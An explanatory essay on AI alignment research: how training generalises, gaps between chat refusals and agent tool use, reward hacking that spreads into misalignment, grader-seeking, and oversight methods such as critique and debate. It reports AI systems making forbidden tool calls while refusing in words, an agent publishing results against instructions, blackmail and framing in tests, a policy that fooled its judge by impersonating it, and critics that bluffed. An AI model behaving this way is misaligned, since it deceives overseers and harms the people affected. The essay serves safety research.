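Suppose a developer rewards a model for refusing to reveal patients' medical records, and every training example is a chat. The model could learn to protect the records everywhere, or only to write a refusal when someone in a chat asks for them. Either would earn full reward, because both produce the same replies in training. If the model then works as an agent with access to a hospital database and has to prepare a report, a habit of refusing in chats may not stop it from querying the records, whereas a habit of protecting them everywhere would.

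Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built small models in which training selects behaviour that fails outside the training tasks. They start from an idealised model that mixes $N$ component policies, each a complete way of behaving:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

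Here $w_i$ is the chance that the model follows component $i$. If reinforcement learning changes only these weights, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward of component $i$ on the training tasks and $\bar r$ is the average for the whole mixture. Components that score above average gain weight. Their behaviour on other tasks appears nowhere in the formula, so it has no influence on which one wins.

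Barzdukas and colleagues put the label "A" or "B" in front of school science questions from ARC. They wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning on an equal mixture of these answers, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 replied as each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions with label A then raised accuracy under that label from 40% to 63% and lowered accuracy under label B from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training under label B had the opposite effect.

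Two larger versions imitate problems that a developer might face. The first, about task coverage, has six labels and twenty characters, each of whom answers under three labels and refuses under the others. Training under labels A, D and F raised accuracy under those three to about 60%, but accuracy under the other three fell to zero. The second, about time, uses the years 2024 to 2027 as labels, and each character answers questions up to a certain year. At first, the model mostly acted as the character who stops at 2024. Training on 2025 questions moved it to the one who stops at 2025, and training on 2026 questions moved it to the one who stops at 2026. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. If a developer kept retraining a model like this on the latest tasks, each update would work on those tasks, but the model would still fail on the following year's.

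These experiments show that training can improve the measured behaviour while ruining the same behaviour elsewhere, even though the model has the necessary skill and does not plan or deceive. They do not show how often this happens. The basic result also held for models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the labels.

But the experimenters put the bad behaviour there themselves, and none of the characters answered under every label. A real model's mixture would probably include some tendency to behave well everywhere. In training, that tendency would earn the same reward as a tendency to behave well only on the training tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two components tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. In the medical records example, the outcome would therefore depend on what the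 model was inclined to do before the chat training.

### Refusals in words and in actions

Real models act differently when they have tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each had a chat version and versions for a model with tools that could, for example, place a trade or retrieve a patient's record. They used fixed rules to classify a tool call as unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data without authorisation. The table gives results for five open models under ordinary prompts. The last column is derived from the study's other figures.

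| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, among requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls, among requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat made an unsafe call less likely for every model. It halved the risk for Llama but made little difference for Qwen. Command R's figures are low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

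The versions with tools also named particular tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes a closer comparison, in which the agent input is the chatbot input plus a role description, instructions for using tools and descriptions of the tools. Safety still fell substantially, and the models' internal activations separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in the agent format. Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker with tools present in four of their five models, and that a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools, so a weaker refusal signal explains at most part of the problem.

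Frontier models show the gap too. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six of them on harmful requests in regulated fields and recorded both the final message and every attempted tool call. With an ordinary system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs contained no forbidden call, compared with only 21% to 33% for the other five models.

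In 21% of runs, GPT-5.2 refused in writing but also attempted a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. A rater who read only the final message would have approved all of these runs, and preference training on such ratings would have reinforced the tool calls along with the refusals.

The scoring is strict. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that looked at the data and then refused would count as a failure. Cartagena and Teixeira also attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools, because it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe in only 11% to 24%. However, this comparison leaves out many of the runs in which a model behaved best, because making no call is often the right response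 to a harmful request.

### Early and late turns

A model's behaviour can also get worse within a single conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal and another copy reply. They tested three open models with two starting requests. A safety classifier labelled 85% to 100% of first replies safe, depending on the model and request, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

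The simulated user's messages generally became less harmful as the conversations went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make later ones more likely. The classifier may also have missed the purpose of innocent-looking follow-ups. The percentages are rough because the study used only two requests and no human checked the labels, but the decline is large and appeared in every combination of model and request.

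Safety can also decline in much shorter conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one, ranging from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for the worst model. This share partly reflects the number of replies, since each is another chance for an unsafe one, but the risk per reply also rose after the first. At most 27% of first replies were unsafe, while 53.7% of the conversations that began safely had an unsafe reply at the very next turn, perhaps because the follow-up questions were harder to handle. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5 over three turns.

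In August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). In May 2026, OpenAI announced training that helps the model connect a request with earlier signs of distress or harmful intent (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*). On difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The announcement doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

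Long agent tasks add another difficulty because the model has to keep following instructions it received hours earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, it was told to share its results only on an internal channel, but it followed another project's instructions and published the results on a public website. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

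OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training on this skill kept a model's conduct acceptable for longer, though it published no figures for the improvement. Forgetting an instruction is partly a failure of ability, so better chat data alone would probably not fix it. Anthropic has acknowledged, in discussing cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that auditing before release had not revealed such severe misalignment.

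### Conduct that depends on the grader

Training also differs from use in that a grader scores the result. A model could therefore learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. This would look like good conduct whenever the grader rewards good conduct. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

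Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted a measure that did not depend on the model writing down such reasoning. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that an opposing authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

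$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader favours the style}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader opposes the style})$$

where each rate is the share of programs in that style. If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the leadership's wishes instead would have a negative gap.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that trained only capabilities. The gap tended to grow during training, while the differences between authorities other than the grader stayed close to zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to whichever authority the articles mentioned. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. In one test,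 the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed for the task.

The measure also worked on models with a known tendency. The average gap was 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards, and 33 for the unmodified model. The main result suggests that capability training can undermine preference training, but it comes from a single training run without safety training, so it does not show how the released o3 behaves. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward this may behave differently on long tasks where it expects no grading or thinks only the result counts.

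### Misconduct that spreads from coding tasks

Bad conduct can spread well beyond the setting where a model learned it, even though good conduct may not carry over from chats to agent tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

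Researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own model training, where cheating could earn reward. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. Training on the documents alone had not caused this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, because nothing in the training rewarded the other misbehaviour.

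Golechha and colleagues trained four models, two from the fully open Olmo family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, on programming problems whose checks they had deliberately left open to cheating. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most runs. When the models' knowledge of the cheats came only from documents, the Olmo models learned to cheat but the gpt-oss models did not.

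The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. In the four document-trained runs that learned to cheat, overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where rates were between 15% and 65%. On two sets of questions, the same models gave misaligned answers at most 7.5% of the time, so a developer who relied on those questions would have missed most of the problem.

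The cause is also less clear in the open models. In two of the four, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result. One Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned in a control run where cheating was impossible. The replication therefore supports the claim that learning to cheat can worsen behaviour elsewhere, but not that it usually does so by much. The rate at which released models cheat on impossible tasks is still concerning, because faulty coding rewards might affect more than code quality.

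### How far better training closed the gap

The simplest remedy is to show the model good conduct in agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues generated situations similar to their tests, in which an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept about 10,000 records in which the agent did not use those means. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on these records and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

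Using the reward model from Anthropic's preference training to choose the training records worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think that this reward model had the same gap as Claude and rated conduct in such situations poorly. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that rates chats accurately will also rate agents' behaviour accurately.

Including reasons in the training responses made a much larger difference. Kutasov and colleagues generated new responses with extra instructions to think carefully about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the agent still declined the unethical option but also explained why. Their most efficient dataset contained no agent tasks, only chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice based on the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude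 to have.

| Training | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Claude Sonnet 4's own | – | 22% |
| Agent records with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent records with good conduct and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more records | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats with advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
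| The same chats, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | not stated | 19% |

Three million tokens of chats that had been through the final rewrite worked as well as 85 million tokens of records that closely resembled the test, so the chat format was not the obstacle. Similar chats without that rewrite hardly helped. This fits the idea that training can favour a broad pattern of behaviour over a narrow one when the examples include the reason for the behaviour. A refusal with an explanation is compatible with fewer rules than a refusal alone.

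Models trained on the advice chats also did better than those trained on the agent records on a broader assessment that neither dataset resembled. Released models show a similar difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

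Teaching a model stated principles can also work before chat training starts. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved well. This reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The advantage persisted through later reinforcement learning. The documents may have given good conduct more weight in the initial mixture of policies. A related Anthropic project, *Model Spec Midtraining*, trains models on the content of their specification, which Anthropic says improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

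Widening the training mixture helped less in the one direct comparison. Kutasov and colleagues took their existing chat environments for reinforcement learning, added descriptions of tools the model did not need to use, and varied the system prompts. The model's behaviour in the agent scenarios improved faster during training, by an amount they call small but significant. This is still encouraging, because the users' requests stayed the same and none of the environments required the model to act as an agent.

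Instructions can narrow the gap between what models refuse in chat and what they do with tools, without any training. When Cartagena and Teixeira told models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. But in 219 runs across the six models, the model still refused in writing while making a forbidden call. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, a similar reminder cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen and from 25% to 23% for Mistral. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of private data in all six frontier models, but didn't detectably change how often they attempted the calls.

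Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its cybersecurity tests for coding agents much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. A model that had learned to be cautious with tools in general would produce the same result, so a developer has to measure both refusal rates to find out whether a model has learned the intended rule.

The largest improvements come from scenarios with an obvious moral choice, where a thoughtful reader of the record could say what the agent should have done. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating. They also do not report testing whether the improvement lasts over very long runs, where OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions.

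## Helping judges with AI assistance, decomposition and debate

Training on good examples only works if somebody can recognise them. On many hard tasks nobody can do this reliably alone, so researchers have looked for ways to improve judgement on the task itself, mostly with help from AI. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experiments, which people cannot grade well if they don't understand the science or its implications.

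Suppose a ministry asks a model whether free school breakfasts improve exam results. The model writes a 100-page report that reviews forty studies, analyses data from 600 schools and concludes that breakfasts help a great deal. But the schools chose whether to join the programme, and those that joined were already improving faster than the rest. The judge is an official who has one afternoon to read the report and no training in statistics. The report is clear and well organised, so the official will probably approve it.

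### The premise that checking is easier than doing

Proposals for helping an official evaluate a report assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike applies this assumption repeatedly. Evaluating the report should be easier than writing it, an AI assistant should make that easier still, and the assistant's comments should be easier to evaluate than the report.

There is some evidence that judging an answer is easier than producing one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, models that solved 60% to 74% of a set of programming problems or grid puzzles judged proposed answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. But this comparison makes judging look easier than it is, because a model that solves 70% of the problems would judge about 70% of its own answers correctly even if it approved all of them.

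The premise fails when checking requires redoing the work. If the official learns that the schools chose to join, they know the analysis is unreliable, but not whether breakfasts help. Only a better analysis could settle that. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty in mathematics. The judge has to decide whether a final answer is correct. Faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer, so a judge who finds a mistake may still have to solve the problem.

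Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to critique, so it is unclear whether more capable models make checking easier.

### Critiques written by a model

In the simplest form of assistance, a second model reads the report and lists possible faults. It might write that the schools volunteered for the programme, and cite a table that shows their results rising before the programme began. The official would probably not have found this problem in an afternoon, but can see the earlier rise in the table in a minute.

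Leike's 2024 talk describes an experiment on this idea at OpenAI. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and documented each one, and OpenAI used these examples to train a critic with RLHF. After training, the critic missed far fewer bugs. Leike estimated that the improvement was equivalent to using about 30 times as much pretraining compute. However, the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs, which made the test easier than real work.

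OpenAI also tested whether the critic made people better judges. Participants had to say whether programs were correct without running them. Their average accuracy was higher with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike called the result a resounding "maybe".

Critics sometimes report faults that do not exist, which may be one reason they help people less than their bug-finding suggests. Suppose that 2 of the 200 passages in the breakfast report contain a serious mistake, and that a critic flags 80% of faulty passages and 10% of sound ones. It will raise about 21 objections, of which fewer than two are real on average. Checking 21 objections is much less work than checking 200 passages, but an official who finds the first ten unfounded may stop reading.

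Developers can also train the policy to write work that is easier to check. In another OpenAI experiment in Leike's talk, an "honest" model tried to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small verifier, while a "sneaky" model tried to convince it of wrong solutions. The verifier learned to tell them apart. People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, they judged the honest model's solutions more accurately and quickly. When the model was trained only for correctness, people's accuracy fell. But the model that wrote checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness, possibly because it had to do all its thinking in the text that the verifier read.

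To measure how much assistance helps, researchers need a task with known answers and judges who do not know them. In sandwiching, a design Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022, non-experts use a model to try to match experts' performance. If officials recognise 30% of flawed reports alone and 60% with a critic, and statisticians recognise 90%, the critic has closed half the gap. Leike points out that developers will at some point have no better experts to hire, which limits this method.

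### Dividing the question

Even with a list of faults, the official still has to decide whether the report is sound overall. Decomposition replaces that question with smaller ones: whether the review found the important studies, whether the analysis of the exam data is valid, whether the costs add up, and whether the recommendation follows from the results. The official can divide each of these again until the parts are small enough to check.

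Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, first trains assistants for the smaller evaluation tasks. One assistant might check whether a cited study supports a sentence, and another whether a comparison between schools is fair. People can judge this work, so developers can train the assistants in the ordinary way. The official then uses the assistants to judge whole reports, and these judgements train a reward model for the report writer. Later, the report writer can help judge something larger, such as a national plan for schools.

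Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in the same year. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. The official splits the breakfast question into ten parts, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. After three rounds, one answer stands in for the answers to 1,000 small questions.

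Nobody has time to check 1,000 answers, and a mistake in one can cause mistakes in the answers that depend on it. If a conclusion depends on all 1,000 and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 37%.

### How debate narrows the work

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to spare the judge most of these questions. Two equally capable models take opposite sides, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge. A debate over the breakfast report might go as follows.

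1. The first model defends the conclusion that breakfasts improve results, and gives the main claims that support it.
2. The second model chooses the claim it thinks is weakest, such as the claim that the comparison between schools is fair.
3. The first model defends that claim with more specific ones, including one that both groups of schools were improving at the same rate beforehand.
4. The second model disputes this and points to the table of earlier results, which the official can read.

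If each claim rests on ten others, there are 1,000 small claims three steps below the conclusion. The official checks only the one that the second model's attacks lead to. The rest should be sound, because the second model had an incentive to attack the weakest claim.

A theoretical result explains the appeal of debate. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an impractically long time. It includes all of NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and probably much more. But optimal play requires each debater to always find the best available argument, which real models may not be able to do.

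### What debate has done for judges

The first experiments used QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer its questions. Debate worked better when only the debaters could read the passage. In this setting, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debates between people helped judges, and Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between strong language models helped weaker ones. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further.

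The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage too, so part of it came from debaters finding the relevant evidence. This would still help an official who has no time to read 100 pages, but it would help less with the statistics, where the difficulty is understanding the evidence. Also in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and others tried debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem. They found smaller gains, and debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

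These experiments often compared debate with consultancy, where one model argues for an answer. In most of these comparisons, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a fairer comparison, in which the consultant defends its own answer. Debate adds a critic that can agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

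| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultant only | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
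| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | -0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge treated its comments as claims to check. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges often just summarised the critic's comments. All five debaters were better at judging answers than at producing them, so this advantage was not enough to make debate useful. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. A simpler prompt also halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair.

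Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals changed hardly any verdicts. This suggests that, for tasks like these, a single critique can replace a debate and takes less effort.

Results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited similar numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs about each topic, then showed them arguments by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, compared with about 50% after consultancy.

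Part of that rise may have had little to do with the quality of the arguments, because a debate that merely confused people into guessing would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. The percentages also imply that there were only about 92 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6% clearly from guessing. A second group of judges, who later discussed the question together, provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, although this gain was not significant once Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run. The discussion did not raise accuracy further. Combining independent votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

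Debate had no consistent effect on model judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A debater can also win votes through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a framing that gave undue weight to early information. These tactics shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

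Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so an arbitrary style would probably have a smaller effect. However, training could select in a similar way, because it reinforces whatever sways the judge.

The weakest judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. A weak judge may find an agreed conclusion easier to follow, but two models with the same blind spot can agree on a mistake.

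### Training against a critic

Helping a judge reach better verdicts on a fixed set of answers may not improve training, because the policy can learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. Their policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote solutions that a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged without an answer key. The judge stayed unchanged throughout training. In the debate runs, the policy also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if a share $r$ of the votes accepted it, the solver earned $r$ and the critic earned $1-r$.

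Without a critic, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, such as a statement that the solution had convinced the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

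With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key. The critic therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6} \approx 45\%$$

of the gap between training with a judge and training with correct labels. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points. On a task without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

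The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error in a long report. When the judge could not reason at length, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the reply was often full of capitals and accusations. In a separate experiment, Wells and colleagues found that a critic's unfounded objections made reward hacking worse, although the solver became more accurate. The two set-ups differed, though. Wells and colleagues' starting model could already solve most of the problems in their easier dataset, and Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to limit the length of its reasoning.

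Debate may also help with one kind of distribution shift. A fixed reward model can become less reliable as the policy changes, but a critic that trains alongside the policy can learn to criticize its new behavior. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critics that did not train with the policy were no better than having no critic.

None of this solves credit assignment. If an agent took 100 steps to prepare the breakfast report, a debate might reveal that it chose the wrong comparison in step 12, but a reward for the whole report would still penalise the other 99 steps. A developer could try to use the critic's objection to penalise only step 12, but the judge would have to be able to tell that step 12 caused the failure. Kenton and colleagues did not test this.

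### When the system is much stronger than its overseer

The judges in these experiments were usually only somewhat weaker than the models they judged. Engels and colleagues studied larger differences in 2025, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes their subject as the probability of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for a backdoor in code, and a war game. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated $\Delta$ points below an opponent has an expected score of

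$$\frac{1}{1+10^{\Delta/400}}$$

which is 24% for a gap of 200 points and 9% for a gap of 400.

The rules of a game can favour the overseer, just as debate is supposed to favour the side that defends the truth. If this advantage is worth 400 points and the system is rated 800 points above the overseer, oversight would succeed 9% of the time. The overseer could instead check a slightly stronger model, which would then help to check the next one. Assuming the steps are independent, two steps of 400 points would each succeed half the time, so both would succeed 25% of the time. Four steps of 200 points would all succeed 33% of the time, but eight steps of 100 points only 27%, because every step adds another chance of failure.

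According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Engels and colleagues found that debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given gap, but that success rates in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger. A plan that relies on a chain of overseers therefore has to keep the gaps small, and cannot assume that a gap that is safe for weaker models will be safe for stronger ones.

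### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater finding a flaw in a false argument. Suppose the breakfast report supports its conclusion with a statistical argument of 100 small steps. Each looks plausible, but five are false, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may have good evidence from elsewhere that the conclusion is wrong, but if it challenges a step at random, the judge will find that step sound 95% of the time.

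Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge cannot simply believe an honest debater who says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. The theoretical guarantee for debate does not cover this problem because it assumes optimal play, and an optimal debater would always find the flaw.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, without having to find the false ones. The prover can then choose a claim and argue that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim in the same way until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

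In the example, the estimator could give each step a 95% probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is only 0.6%, so the argument gives almost no support to the conclusion. The prover cannot gain by disputing the estimates, because 95% is the right probability for a step chosen without knowing which are false.

The same method can make a correct argument look weak. If all 100 steps are true but the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, their combined probability is 37%. The prover would have to show that 99% should have been 100%, a difference too small for a judge to notice in a few checks. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. For example, a conclusion that requires only most of 100 independent findings to be true is hardly affected when each probability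 falls to 99%.

Irving lists three requirements: stability, a compact argument, and a prover that knows how to answer the claims correctly. He says the last condition matters because, without it, a mathematical rewriting could give any problem enough independent evidence to make it stable.

We don't know whether important real arguments meet these conditions. Irving also says that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hopes for more studies with people and datasets that test for the problem. Good results on detective stories or programming puzzles are therefore little evidence that debate would work on an argument with hundreds of uncertain steps.

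### Judgement calls and correlated evidence

Even if both debaters are honest and capable, some small questions remain hard to judge. For example, the breakfast report might raise the question of how far results from a trial in small rural schools apply to large city ones. The official can read a good summary of both and still not know, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, which is not true of much research. They still consider decomposition useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this holds for the research that concerns them.

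Their second objection concerns putting the parts back together. They consider a developer who wants to know whether a new AI agent is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Another agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the new agent is not scheming. All ten may depend on the same theory of how such agents behave, so they could all be misleading for the same reason.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before any research, and each paper reports a test that a scheming agent would pass half the time and any other agent would always pass. Passing ten independent tests would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory behind all the tests is wrong, and that if it is, every agent passes every test. Then passing all ten would only lower the chance of scheming to about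 17%. A judge who checked the papers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing protocol handles combining evidence into a safety assessment well. Debate usually breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities, and how they are related may be unknown. Asking an agent to select a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the developer would then have to trust the selection.

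The problem could also affect prover–estimator debate, because many findings that rest on the same assumption make a conclusion less stable than independent findings would. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions, and people could then examine the new studies more closely.

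### Yudkowsky and Irving

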